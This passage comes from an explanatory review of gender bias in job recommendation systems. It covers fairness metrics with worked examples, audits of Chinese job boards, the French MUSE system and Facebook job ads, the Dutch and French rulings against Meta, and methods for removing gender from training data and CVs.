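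Errors can also cancel within a gender. Vassøy and Langseth describe one variant that averages the size of each person's error, ignoring its direction. In the example, the average error is then 23.1 points for women and 39.4 for men, a gap of 16.3 points instead of zero. The average is higher for men because their outcomes are more mixed and so harder to predict.

Two further measures separate the directions. Underestimation unfairness counts only scores that are too low, which matters most when a missed suggestion is costly:

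|max(0, −W) − max(0, −M)| = |0 − 6.4| = 6.4 points

Overestimation unfairness replaces −W and −M with W and M. It is also 6.4 points here. This measure is useful when irrelevant suggestions waste people's time.

By these measures, the model overestimates women as engineers and underestimates men. Value unfairness equals the difference between the gap in scores (7.2 points) and the gap in the data (20 points), so a model that scored women at 10% and men at 30% would have no value unfairness. The measure therefore uses the existing division of work as the correct answer. Yao and Huang acknowledge that they assume ratings reflect true preferences, and that real ratings may not. For example, a student's rating of a course also depends on whether the class was welcoming.

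Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses, so the true preferences were known. They made the data unrepresentative in two ways, by making women who enjoy science and technology scarce and by changing how often each group rated each kind of course. Either change raised all four error measures, and the two together raised them most. Non-parity rose sharply when the rating rates were skewed but barely changed when these women were scarce, so it can miss harm from under-representation.

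### Equal opportunity and recall

Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as an equal chance of a recommendation among people who had the outcome in question:

P(recommended | woman, engineer) = P(recommended | man, engineer)

The system recommends engineering to 2 of the 10 female engineers (20%) and 24 of the 30 male engineers (80%), a gap of 60 percentage points. A stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal rates among non-engineers. Among them, the system recommends engineering to 18 of the 90 women (20%) and 56 of the 70 men (80%), so the gap is the same.

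A perfect system satisfies both conditions. Their weakness is that they rely on recorded outcomes. If a woman would have liked engineering but expected rejection and became a teacher, she counts as a non-engineer. Equal opportunity then doesn't measure whether the system ever shows her an engineering job.

The recall gap, women's recall@k minus men's, applies a similar idea to all jobs at once, but pooling the jobs can reverse the result. Suppose accounting competes with engineering for the last place on the list, and people who liked the page see accounting while the rest see engineering. Suppose also that 20 women and 20 men are accountants, who like the page as often as others of their gender, and that everyone who is neither an accountant nor an engineer works in an occupation that appears on every list. The lists then contain the actual occupation of 88 women (16 accountants, 2 engineers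 and 70 others) and 78 men (4 accountants, 24 engineers and 50 others). Women's recall is 10 points higher, although the lists omit engineering for 8 of the 10 female engineers. MUSE's higher recall for women therefore does not show that it serves women in male-dominated occupations well.

### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, compare ratios of rates instead of differences. Their measure, epsilon (ε), is the smallest number for which the following holds for every outcome and every pair of groups:

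e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group 1) / P(outcome | group 2) ≤ e^ε

If the rates are equal, ε is 0. With an ε of ln 3, one group can be up to three times as likely as another to get an outcome. The measure extends the "80% rule", an American guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to ε = 0.2231. In the example, the ratio is 80/20 = 4, so ε is ln 4, or about 1.39.

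Ratios give more weight to rare jobs than differences do. A job that a system recommends to 2% of women and 8% of men also has an ε of ln 4, but a parity gap of only 6 percentage points.

Islam and colleagues calculate ε for each job from predicted scores and average the results, and they also base a training penalty on this measure. Vassøy and Langseth point out that averaging gives a weaker guarantee than using the ε of the worst job. Calculating ε from scores rather than decisions can also make it much smaller. The engineering scores in the example have a ratio of 23.6/16.4 = 1.44, which gives an ε of only 0.36. Foulds and colleagues report a similar discrepancy on census data, where a classifier trained to be fair had an ε of 0.43 based on its probabilities and 1.60 based on its decisions.

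Subtracting the ε of the training data from the ε of the system gives a measure of bias amplification. In the training data, men are three times as likely as women to be engineers, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. The difference is 0.29 for the recommendations, so they amplify the bias, and −0.73 for the scores, so they reduce it.

The definition also covers combinations of characteristics, such as gender and race. A limit on ε for the combined groups also holds for gender alone, but a limit for gender alone may not hold for the combined groups. In an illustrative admissions example by Foulds and colleagues, ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for the two combined.

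### Swapping the declared gender

An attribute-swap audit submits profiles that are identical except for declared gender, and counts any systematic difference in their recommendations as unfair. In the Chinese audit by Zhang and Kuhn, the two profiles in a pair logged in at the same time, and the researchers collected their first lists before either profile had viewed or applied for anything. They then calculated the set difference rate:

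set difference rate = jobs on only one profile's list / length of that list

If 2 of the 20 jobs on each list are missing from the other, the rate is 10%. The rate doesn't measure whether one list is better than the other, so Zhang and Kuhn also compared the pay, requirements and wording of the jobs that differed. Any gap between those jobs is smaller when averaged over the full lists, because the lists share their other jobs. If the jobs shown only to women pay 2% less than those shown only to men, and they make up a tenth of the list, the average pay on the women's list is about 0.2% lower.

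The test needs no access to the software and no statistical adjustment for skill. A systematic difference proves that the system uses declared gender, or the name that goes with it. Finding no difference proves much less. In the example, gender is not an input to the model, so swapping it changes nothing and the audit finds no difference, even though the parity gap is 60 points. MUSE would pass for the same reason, even though it gives different recommendations to women and men with the same search criteria.

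Real women's and men's profiles differ in many details that the audit holds constant. Zhang and Kuhn also gave each pair of profiles the same current and desired occupation, so they expected to detect mainly steering within an occupation, such as toward jobs with different hours, and not steering of women out of male-dominated work.

### Why the measures disagree

The preceding section also described a model that has no information about anyone and one that has everyone's gender. The table shows the measures for all three models, for engineering only.

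| Measure | Knows nothing | Knows the page | Knows gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0 | 60 points | 100 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 60 points | 100 points |
| Non-parity of scores | 0 | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| Value unfairness | 20 points | 12.8 points | 0 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε from recommendations | 0 | 1.39 | Infinite |
| ε from scores | 0 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
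| Lists that change in an attribute swap | None | None | All |

Non-parity and value unfairness add up to 20 points in every column, so for these models, lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Non-parity is zero when men and women get equal scores, and value unfairness is zero when the gap in scores matches the 20-point gap in the data. The model with no information passes almost every test because it recommends engineering to nobody, not even the 40 engineers. Absolute unfairness is the same for that model as for one that recommends engineering to every man and no woman.

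### The conditional gap

Researchers with access to a system's user data can compare real women and men who asked for the same things. Bied and colleagues do this for MUSE. Let Y be some feature of a person's top recommended ad, such as weekly hours. Let G be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let Z be the person's search criteria and qualifications. The raw gap is the difference in averages:

δ = E[Y | G = 1] − E[Y | G = 0]

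The conditional gap is τ in the following model, where μ(Z) is the average for men with criteria Z:

Y = μ(Z) + τG + noise

Only the difference that Z does not explain counts as potentially unfair. Exact matching is impractical, because Z includes 110 possible target occupations and dozens of other items. The researchers instead use double machine learning, which takes its name from two prediction models. One predicts Y from Z without using gender, giving m(Z). The other predicts the probability that a person with criteria Z is a woman, giving p(Z). The predictions for each person come from models trained without that person's data. The last step estimates τ from what the two models failed to predict:

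Y − m(Z) = τ(G − p(Z)) + noise

Suppose five people have identical criteria. Four are women whose top ads offer 23 hours a week, and one is a man whose top ad offers 33. The average is 25 hours, and the predicted probability of being a woman is 0.8. With women coded as 1 and men as 0, each woman is 2 hours below the average and her code is 0.2 above the predicted probability, while the man is 8 hours above the average and his code is 0.8 below. Dividing −2 by 0.2, or 8 by −0.8, gives a τ of −10 hours.

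If all five were women, G − p(Z) would be zero for each of them, and they could not be used to estimate τ. The method therefore needs comparable women and men throughout the data, a condition known as common support. Bied and colleagues kept only people whose predicted probability of being a woman was between 5% and 95%. Of the 358,682 job seekers registered in one week of 2022, 234,145 remained. The excluded 35% had the profiles most typical of one gender, so the conditional gap does not cover the most segregated part of the market.

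The size of the gap also depends on the prediction method. The estimated conditional gap in recommendations of male-dominated occupations was 3.3 percentage points with random forests, 3.5 with a linear method called lasso, and 11.0 with XGBoost, another common method. The researchers describe their results as robust, and the direction is the same with all three methods, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain because the largest estimate is more than three times the smallest.

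### What to hold constant

A conditional gap also depends on what Z includes. In the engineering example, τ is zero if Z includes liking the page, because women and men who liked it get the same recommendations. If Z is empty, τ is −60 points. Liking a page is no reason to withhold engineering jobs, so it does not belong in Z. Suppose the same 80 women and 20 men had instead asked for part-time work, and most engineering jobs were full-time. Every number in the example would stay the same, yet many people would judge the 60-point gap differently. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that no test using only gender, outcomes and predictions can distinguish certain situations that seem to call for different judgments.

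One side of the dispute holds that gaps which follow stated preferences serve users. Bied and colleagues call such gaps potentially justifiable from the user's perspective. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) formalizes this view by requiring that similarly qualified people get similar outcomes, except where a difference matches their own preferences. Requiring similar outcomes regardless of preferences can leave the people it is meant to protect with something they like less. A related condition, envy-freeness, requires that nobody prefer someone else's outcome to their own. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) describes a version for advertising, in which everyone interested in job ads sees the same number of them. An additional rule gives them the same mix of job ads, so that women do not get the low-paid ones.

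These rules do not justify every gap. In the original example, 8 female and 6 male engineers are never recommended engineering, and they would presumably prefer the list shown to someone who had not liked the page. Participants in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021) accepted more suggestions from a gender-aware system than from a debiased one, which is some evidence that users favor gendered suggestions.

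The other side replies that constraints and expectations shape what people say they want. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) points to workplace norms, expected caregiving and the career consequences of different working arrangements. It also cites research in which gender differences in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. Someone may therefore ask for part-time work because of what they expect to have to do at home, or because they don't fully understand how it will affect their long-term pay. Foulds and colleagues argue similarly that unequal treatment earlier in life can affect qualifications, so a fairness measure that holds qualifications constant counts the effects of that treatment as fair.

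Foulds and colleagues generally favor parity, but they accept that some differences have legitimate explanations, such as which department a student applied to. There, they calculate ε within each department and report the worst result. If a request for part-time work counts as a legitimate explanation, the same method lowers ε in the example from 1.39 to zero.

It is hard to recommend jobs with similar pay to men and women while also following each user's preferences. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) describes a hypothetical operator who wants similarly qualified men and women to see jobs of similar rank and pay, even if men click more optimistically on high-paying ads. Some users, however, would accept lower pay for a shorter commute or flexible hours. The operator therefore has to choose salary as the outcome that matters and control its distribution directly, rather than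 rely only on personal preference.

Bied and colleagues put desired working hours in Z but left out the number of children, which MUSE also uses. If a mother asks for part-time work and gets part-time ads, the method treats this as her preference. If she asks for full-time work and gets part-time ads because she has children, the difference can show up in the conditional gap. This sensibly separates what people requested from what the system inferred about them, but it can't show whether they would have made the same request under fairer conditions. The researchers accept that a policymaker might want parity where social norms produced the preferences. Publishing the raw gap alongside the conditional one at least lets readers see how much adjusting for Z changes the result.

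### Users who are neither women nor men

Most of these measures compare two groups. The four Chinese job boards require users to register as male or female, the French data record gender as a binary variable, and Islam and colleagues assume a gender binary when they calculate ε. Non-binary people are missing from the results or counted in a group that does not describe them.

Yao and Huang suggest that a study of science courses could compare men with a combined group of women and non-binary people. This keeps the formulas simple but can hide poor treatment of the smaller group. If a system recommends engineering to 49 of 98 women but to neither of 2 non-binary people, the combined rate is 49%, almost the same as the women's rate of 50%.

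Differential fairness works with any number of groups, because ε depends only on the highest and lowest rates. It also gives small groups full weight. Foulds and colleagues contrast it with subgroup fairness, an earlier measure that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, so a 50-point gap for 1% of users counts as half a point.

Very small groups are still hard to measure. To avoid dividing by zero, researchers often add a small constant to the counts, which pulls extreme rates toward the middle. With a constant of 1, the rate for two people who never see a job becomes (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%. A reliable estimate would require a registration form with more than two gender options and enough people who choose the additional ones.

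## What audits of real systems have found

Outsiders audit job recommenders by opening accounts on a job board or buying job ads on a social network, while researchers with access to a system's user data analyze it. The results can look inconsistent, in large part because the audits held different things constant. On four Chinese job boards, the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less than those recommended to men, while in a test on Facebook, 91% of the people who saw ads for mechanics were men.

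### Identical profiles on four Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn ran the most tightly controlled of these audits between July 2020 and April 2021. On each of China's four largest job boards, they picked 35 job types, each a narrow combination of industry and occupation. Some were mostly male (software engineers, couriers), some mostly female (front-desk staff, accountants) and some mixed (data analysts). For every job type in each of four cities, they created profiles for a young man and a young woman with three years of experience, and for an older man and an older woman with thirteen. This produced 560 profiles per board, or 2,240 in all. The man and woman in each pair differed only in gender and first name.

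The boards returned 177,320 recommendations, most of them sensible. About 90% of the recommended jobs required no more education or experience than the profile had, and 84% paid more than the profile's lowest acceptable wage. Within a pair of profiles, 12.4% of the ads appeared on only one of the two lists, ranging from 8.1% on one board to 15.7% on another.

Some of that 12.4% probably has nothing to do with gender. Job boards often spread good vacancies across users so that they don't all apply for the same ones, and the available ads can change between requests. Every pair consisted of a man and a woman, so the experiment didn't measure how much the lists of two identical men would have differed. Comparing the ads that only the man in a pair saw with those that only the woman saw (both called one-gender ads here) gives better evidence of bias.

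| Women's ads compared with men's | One-gender ads, whole experiment | One-gender ads, first lists | All ads, whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | 3,118 yuan (1.5%) lower | 2,389 yuan lower (not significant) | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 0.17 years (7.2%) less | 0.17 years less | 0.9% less |
| Firm has 1,000 or more workers | 2.6 points less often | 3.0 points less often | 1% less often |
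| Stereotypically female wording | 0.576 standard deviations more | 0.549 more | 0.072 more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.132 standard deviations less | 0.117 less | 0.016 less |

The figures for all ads are roughly 0.124 times those for one-gender ads. The education that employers asked for did not differ significantly. Zhang and Kuhn also estimated how advertised pay varies with education and firm size, and found that differences in those two features were enough to explain the whole pay gap.

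The researchers scored the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads against four outside sources: published word lists, a survey of American workers, a survey of Chinese workers, and ChatGPT. A word's female score is roughly the number of sources that classify it as female. "Patient" scores 4, "careful" 2 and "flexible" 1, so an ad containing all three scores 7. The largest difference was in the word "figure", meaning body shape, which was 18 percentage points more common in the ads only women saw than in those only men saw. "Careful" was 9 points more common and "marriage leave" 7. Mentions of leadership were 5 points more common in the ads only men saw, and mentions of work under pressure 4. When the ads that both saw are included, the difference for "figure" shrinks from 18 points to a little over 2.

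The wording gap was widest for profiles seeking mostly female or entry-level jobs, while the pay gap was widest for those seeking mostly male jobs. But an ad's wording only weakly predicted who saw it. Among ads shown to only the man or only the woman, stereotypically female content explained 9% of the variation in which of them saw the ad. Pay, education, experience and firm size together explained 1.4%.

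Zhang and Kuhn report the same underlying estimate in two versions of their study, but the bias looks much bigger in the earlier one. In the August 2024 abstract, women's jobs contain 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female content than men's, a difference they describe as much larger than the others. In the November 2025 abstract, they give the difference as 0.07 and call the bias modest. The 0.58 is the 0.576 in the table, which leaves out the seven ads in eight that both profiles saw. The 0.072 figure includes those ads, so it is the right measure of how different a woman's list looks from a man's. The larger figure describes only the ads that differ between the two lists.

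### What the rounds of the Chinese audit can separate

Zhang and Kuhn designed the experiment so that the boards received one new kind of information at a time. The first lists could reflect only the contents of each profile. The lists collected two weeks later could also reflect recruiters' reactions, and the lists after that could also reflect applications sent from the profiles. The researchers sent 30 applications from each profile, in three batches of ten.

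The first lists show that the boards use gender. A board can recommend jobs to a new user by comparing the profile with the text of the ads. It can also find existing users with similar profiles and recommend the jobs they applied for, or jobs from recruiters who liked them. All of these methods start by comparing the new profile with ads or other profiles. If that comparison ignored gender, the system would treat the man and the woman the same. They might still get different ads by chance, but the women would not consistently get the ads that call for carefulness.

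In the first lists, the ads shown only to men differed from those shown only to women by nearly as much, on average, as in the experiment as a whole. The differences in wording and experience were clearly significant, and the difference in firm size was borderline. The boards must therefore use declared gender or the first name that goes with it. Zhang and Kuhn think the name is an unlikely source, because the boards have a gender field and Chinese rules do not explicitly prohibit matching algorithms from using it.

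Zhang and Kuhn conclude that content-based matching is the main driver of the bias, and that the actions of workers and recruiters contribute relatively little. They note that these "actions" are only those of the invented profiles and of the recruiters who came across them. Suppose a board has trained its matching model on ten years of applications, and the model has learned that women tend to apply for administrative jobs. When a new woman registers, it ranks those jobs higher for her. The experiment counts this as content-based matching because the model uses only her profile, even though it learned the pattern from thousands of other people's applications. The audit therefore does not rule out historical data as a source of the bias, and its results are what one would expect if the boards had learned from a segregated labour market.

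Even for the profiles' own histories, "relatively little" may be an understatement. Zhang and Kuhn reason that the first lists account for essentially all of the gaps, because the wording gap was 0.549 on those lists and 0.576 over the whole experiment. But both figures cover only ads shown to one gender, which became more common during the experiment. These made up 7.3% of the ads on the first lists of 20, so the wording gap over all ads on those lists was 0.549 × 0.073, or about 0.040, compared with an average of 0.072 for the whole experiment. On this calculation, the first lists explain a little over half of the average wording gap, and the rest arose because the two genders' lists became less alike.

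Recruiters probably contributed to that drift. After the first two weeks, ten more recruiter views of a pair were associated with about one more ad per hundred being shown to only one gender. A shortage of workers in some occupations could raise both recruiter views and one-gender ads, but the researchers' checks suggest that it does not explain the whole relationship. The two versions of the paper differ on whether the profiles' own applications to jobs the boards suggested also widened the gap. The 2024 version reports "essentially no evidence" that they did, while in the 2025 version the researchers interpret the growth in female wording as a sign that they did. That growth came disproportionately from the two boards with more highly skilled users.

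The gaps are small partly because the study's design left the boards little room to steer women out of an occupation. The profiles also stated no preferences about flexible hours, night work or travel, and the boards in effect guessed them from gender. Zhang and Kuhn point out that such guesses help women who want what most women want, but make the search harder for other women. They suggest that boards ask people directly. The lists are more than five years old and predate language-model recommenders such as LinkedIn's.

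### French recommendations compared with French hires

MUSE, the French research system, has no gender field to swap, so Bied and colleagues examined the top ad it would recommend to each real job seeker registered in one week of 2022. MUSE was trained on real hires, but the French employment service was not using it to recommend jobs when the results were published in 2023. Job seekers had therefore not received these recommendations from the service.

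| Women's top ad compared with men's | All job seekers | People with comparable profiles | Same people, after accounting for search criteria and qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2.3% lower | 1.6% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Male-dominated occupation | 41 points less often | 22 points less often | 3.3 points less often |
| Permanent contract | 4.0 points less often | 3.4 points less often | 1.4 points less often |
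| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 2.0 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| Distance from home | 0.5 km nearer | 0.2 km nearer | 0.4 km farther |

The pay gap fell from 2.3% to 0.4% in two steps. Leaving out the third of job seekers who had too few counterparts of the other gender reduced it to 1.6%, and almost halved the gap in male-dominated occupations. Accounting for search criteria and qualifications then reduced the pay gap to 0.4%. Bied and colleagues say that these factors leave 17% of the pay gap unexplained, but they divide 0.4 by 2.3, and those two gaps were measured on different groups of people. Among the job seekers who were kept, the unexplained share is 0.4/1.6, or a quarter.

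Bied and colleagues give two reasons why the pay gaps they found are smaller than those economists usually find for the working population as a whole. Many of the jobs open to registered job seekers in France pay close to the minimum wage, which leaves little room for women's ads to pay less. They could also account for an unusually detailed set of job seekers' stated wishes.

They then compared the recommendations with what people had done. Among comparable people who found work, women's jobs paid 1.0% less than men's and were 3.4 points less likely to be permanent. In MUSE's top ads for the same people, the gaps were 0.5% and 2.7 points. Neither gap differs significantly from the one in hires, so the safest conclusion is that MUSE reproduced the existing gaps in pay and contracts. Its gaps were clearly smaller than those in hires only for male-dominated occupations and weekly hours, as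 described earlier.

Bied and colleagues also compared MUSE's recommendations with people's applications, to check for bias learned from employers. If employers were turning women away from better-paid jobs, a system trained on hires might learn to recommend those jobs to women less often than women apply for them. The study found no sign of this. Women applied for jobs that paid 1.2% less than the jobs comparable men applied for, and the gap in MUSE's top recommendations for the same people was 1.1%. For permanent contracts, the gap was 2.3 points in applications and 2.1 points in recommendations. However, this comparison could miss some of the effect of employers' bias, because women may not apply for jobs where they expect to be rejected.

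Distance from home is the exception. Women applied for jobs 4.3 km closer to home than comparable men, and took jobs 1.7 km closer. MUSE's top ads for women were about half a kilometre farther away than men's. If women wanted the shorter journey, these recommendations served them worse, even though nearly closing the gap looks like progress on a simple measure of equal treatment.

Having gaps no larger than those in hires is a modest standard for a system that learned from those hires. Meeting it rules out amplification in the average top ad, but a recommender can do so while passing on every inequality in its training data. The French system omits gender, yet its gaps were not obviously smaller than those on the Chinese boards, which use it. The unexplained pay gap was 0.4% in France and the experimental pay gap was 0.2% in China, though the two labour markets and methods differ too much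 for a ranking.

An algorithm can produce a larger gender gap than people do. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared recruiters with an algorithm at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where the software ranks candidates for recruiters, not jobs for job seekers. For each of 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, the algorithm suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter either looked through them before searching the CV database or skipped them. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.699 for the algorithm's top picks, 0.813 for candidates contacted by recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.854 when recruiters used both the list and their own searches. They conclude that the combination is fairest. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and difficulty,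 and the ratio counts everyone with a CV online, whether or not they suit the job. If recruiters used the list less often for electricians' jobs, for example, that alone could raise the combined figure. The paper also gives the combination's advantage over recruiters alone as 0.063, although 0.854 − 0.813 is 0.041. The evidence is stronger that the algorithm alone did worse than recruiters who used its list, because the two can be compared on the same vacancies. On those vacancies, the ratio was 0.710 for the algorithm's top picks and 0.854 for the candidates recruiters contacted.

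### Job ads on Facebook

On a social network, an employer pays for a job ad and the platform chooses which users see it. The ad competes for space with retail and other ads, which can create a gender gap even if the system hasn't learned which jobs men and women tend to do. Lambrecht and Tucker bought job ads on Facebook for a field experiment published in 2019, and women were less likely than men to see them. According to Zhang and Kuhn's summary of the explanation, retailers pay more to reach women, so a system built to spend advertisers' money efficiently showed women the retail ads and men the job ads. Suppose an employer bids 10 cents to show a job ad to anyone, while a shop bids 12 cents to reach a woman and 8 cents to reach a man. The shop outbids the employer for women, so only men see the job ad. Job boards don't carry retail ads, so this cause doesn't apply to the Chinese results.

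Other researchers have also bought ads and checked who received them. Zhang and Kuhn single out two of these studies, *Discrimination through Optimization* by Ali and colleagues (2019) and *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by Imana and colleagues (2021). An auditor can get the gender split from the statistics a platform gives its advertisers, or assemble an audience in advance and track which part of it the ad reaches.

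Either way, the auditor knows very little about the individuals who saw the ad. If more men than women see an ad for lorry drivers, that may be because more men have the licence. Imana and colleagues dealt with this by comparing ads for pairs of similar jobs. Selling jewellery and selling cars both take sales skills, so Imana and colleagues count delivery as non-discriminatory if women make up the same share of the audience for both ads. Zhang and Kuhn consider this a weak control for qualifications, and a car dealer might want someone who knows about cars. Comparing two ads is still a much better test than looking at the audience for one, because anything that makes women generally cheaper or more expensive to reach should affect both ads alike.

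The tests that led to legal action were the simpler kind. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. Ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that the audience for the mechanic ads was 91% male.

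In the terms used earlier, this is close to a raw parity gap. The Facebook tests didn't adjust for any differences between men and women, such as qualifications or interest, or for what other advertisers were paying. The Chinese audit removed almost every difference except the gender label, so comparing its 0.2% with the Facebook figure doesn't show that Facebook is hundreds of times more biased. But the raw figure better describes the practical problem for a woman who would like to be a mechanic, since she is unlikely to see the ad whatever the cause.

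The Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes then filed four complaints. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued the first decision, Opinion 2025-17, on 18 February 2025. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the Institute found indirect gender discrimination by Meta Platforms Ireland in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Discrimination is indirect when a practice that looks neutral puts one sex at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, so finding it does not require proof that gender was an input.

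*The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the Institute's reasoning. The Institute treated the display of job ads as a service, which brings it under Dutch equal-treatment law. It accepted that the Global Witness tests established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute, and found that Meta had not done so. It also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its advertising algorithm produces stereotyping and to take measures that neutralise it, and that Meta had not shown it met this duty.

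Shifting the burden in this way largely gets around the weakness of outside audits. Global Witness could not rule out innocent explanations for the skew, because only Meta has the data on users, bids and predicted clicks. A researcher would call such evidence inconclusive, but under the Dutch reasoning it was enough to require an answer from Meta. The reasoning does not settle what caused the skew, which matters for any remedy. If the skew comes from the prices other advertisers pay, removing gender from the model that predicts clicks would leave much of it in place.

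The French decision followed on 10 October 2025, when the Défenseur des Droits, France's independent rights watchdog, ruled on a complaint that the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, had brought with Global Witness. The ruling found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The watchdog classified this too as indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure that job ads reach users without discrimination, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, and HCAMag reports that it gave Meta three months to act. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the ruling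 in early November.

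## Correcting the data and removing gender from user profiles

Developers can try to remove gender bias before a recommender ranks anything, by changing the records it learns from or the profiles it compares with jobs. The simplest method deletes the gender field, and the most elaborate trains a second neural network to detect remaining traces of gender. All of these methods are difficult because many details in a person's record are related to gender, and some of them also help predict which jobs would suit that person.

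### Deleting the gender field

Computer scientists call leaving gender out of a model's input "fairness through unawareness". Vassøy and Langseth note that researchers widely reject it as a definition of fairness because it ignores the bias implicit in other attributes. Removing gender does stop a system from treating a man and a woman with otherwise identical profiles differently, so it should remove the gaps that Zhang and Kuhn found in the Chinese boards' first lists, provided first names are removed too. It is less effective against proxies. In the invented population, a model that has no gender field but has data on who likes the page still recommends engineering to 20 women and 80 men.

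Gender is harder to remove from free text than from a form. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) studied 904,576 CVs from the Dutch company DPG Recruitment, with all names, dates and contact details removed. They had inferred each person's gender from the first name, and trained a classifier to predict it from the remaining text. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of rating a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. Guessing would give 50%.

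Some of that accuracy must come from occupation, since a résumé full of nursing jobs probably belongs to a woman. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tried to remove this effect. They started with 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms and paired men with women who had similar experience, education and skills, which left 348,000 résumés. They then removed gendered information step by step.

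| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "salesman" and "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same items | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | Language model | 0.72 |
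| Also the next 10,000 | Language model | 0.64 |
| Also the next 20,000 | Language model | 0.54 |

The revealing terms included "scout" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet" and "receptionist" for women. Deleting terms until the gender classifier's AUC fell to about 0.7 did not hurt a separate model that predicted which applicants would get a callback, but further deletions made its predictions worse. The lowest AUCs are also optimistic, because the researchers did not retrain the gender classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found clues in the remaining words.

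Software that writes CVs can add clues to a person's gender. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 real job-matching profiles, none of which stated a gender, with 40 names, and had language models write a German CV for every combination. They then deleted the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier could still recover the gender of the assigned name, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. Both are small, older models, and people's own writing may differ. But a job seeker who has a chatbot polish a CV could give the recommender a proxy for gender that the original didn't contain.

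### Balancing the number of women and men

Resampling means copying records from the smaller group, or dropping records from the larger one, until the training data contain equal numbers of women and men. This can help when a model serves a group badly because the group is small. In the earlier example of 90 men and 10 women on a programming course, counting each woman nine times raises the single rate the model gives everyone from 43% to 55%. The error falls from 27 points to 15 for women and rises from 3 to 15 for men. But the copies add no information, so the model still learns about women from the same ten people.

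Balancing the number of women and men in the data does not correct occupational segregation. The invented population already has 100 women and 100 men, but 10 of the women and 30 of the men are engineers. If it had started with 200 women, 20 of them engineers, randomly removing half of the women would leave about 10 engineers among the remaining 100.

To balance occupations, a developer has to weight each combination of gender and job separately. Suppose each female engineer counts as 2 people, each other woman as 0.89, each male engineer as 0.67 and each other man as 1.14. Women and men then both have 20 engineers per 100 people. Engineers also make up 20% of both those who like the page and those who do not, so liking the page no longer predicts whether someone is an engineer, and the model scores everyone at 20%.

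This works in the example because liking the page is related to engineering only through gender. In real data it has several drawbacks. One female engineer now counts three times as much as one male engineer, so a few women's unusual records can distort the model. Weighting cannot help if the data contain no women in an occupation, such as roofing. Most vacancies end in a single hire, so the developer must first group vacancies into occupations, and any gender gap within an occupation remains. The weights also impose parity even where the difference follows from what people asked for. Islam and colleagues use simple resampling as a baseline for testing their own method, which penalises gender gaps during training.

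### Replacing gendered words

Rus and colleagues also tried replacing gendered words in the texts with neutral ones, such as "he" and "she" with "they", and "man" and "woman" with "person". They used eleven word pairs in English and Dutch, then trained new word embeddings on the edited texts. The AUC for predicting gender fell only from 0.94 to 0.93.

They then matched 10,000 CVs to vacancies. With the original embeddings, the jobs matched to women paid about 1,680 euros a year less than those matched to men. With the rewritten texts, the gap was 1,900 euros. Pay varied widely, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the replacements helped. The list of replacements was short and some were crude. For example, the Dutch word "zijn" means "to be" as well as "his", so replacing it everywhere would garble many sentences that have nothing to do with gender.

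Removing gendered words achieves more when the text states gender openly. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic CVs whose short biographies contained names, pronouns and titles. A classifier identified gender correctly for 97% to 99.5% of the CVs, depending on which of nine embedding models was used. After they removed these markers, it was still right for 75% to 80%. Names had already been removed from the Dutch CVs, so there was less left for word replacement to remove.

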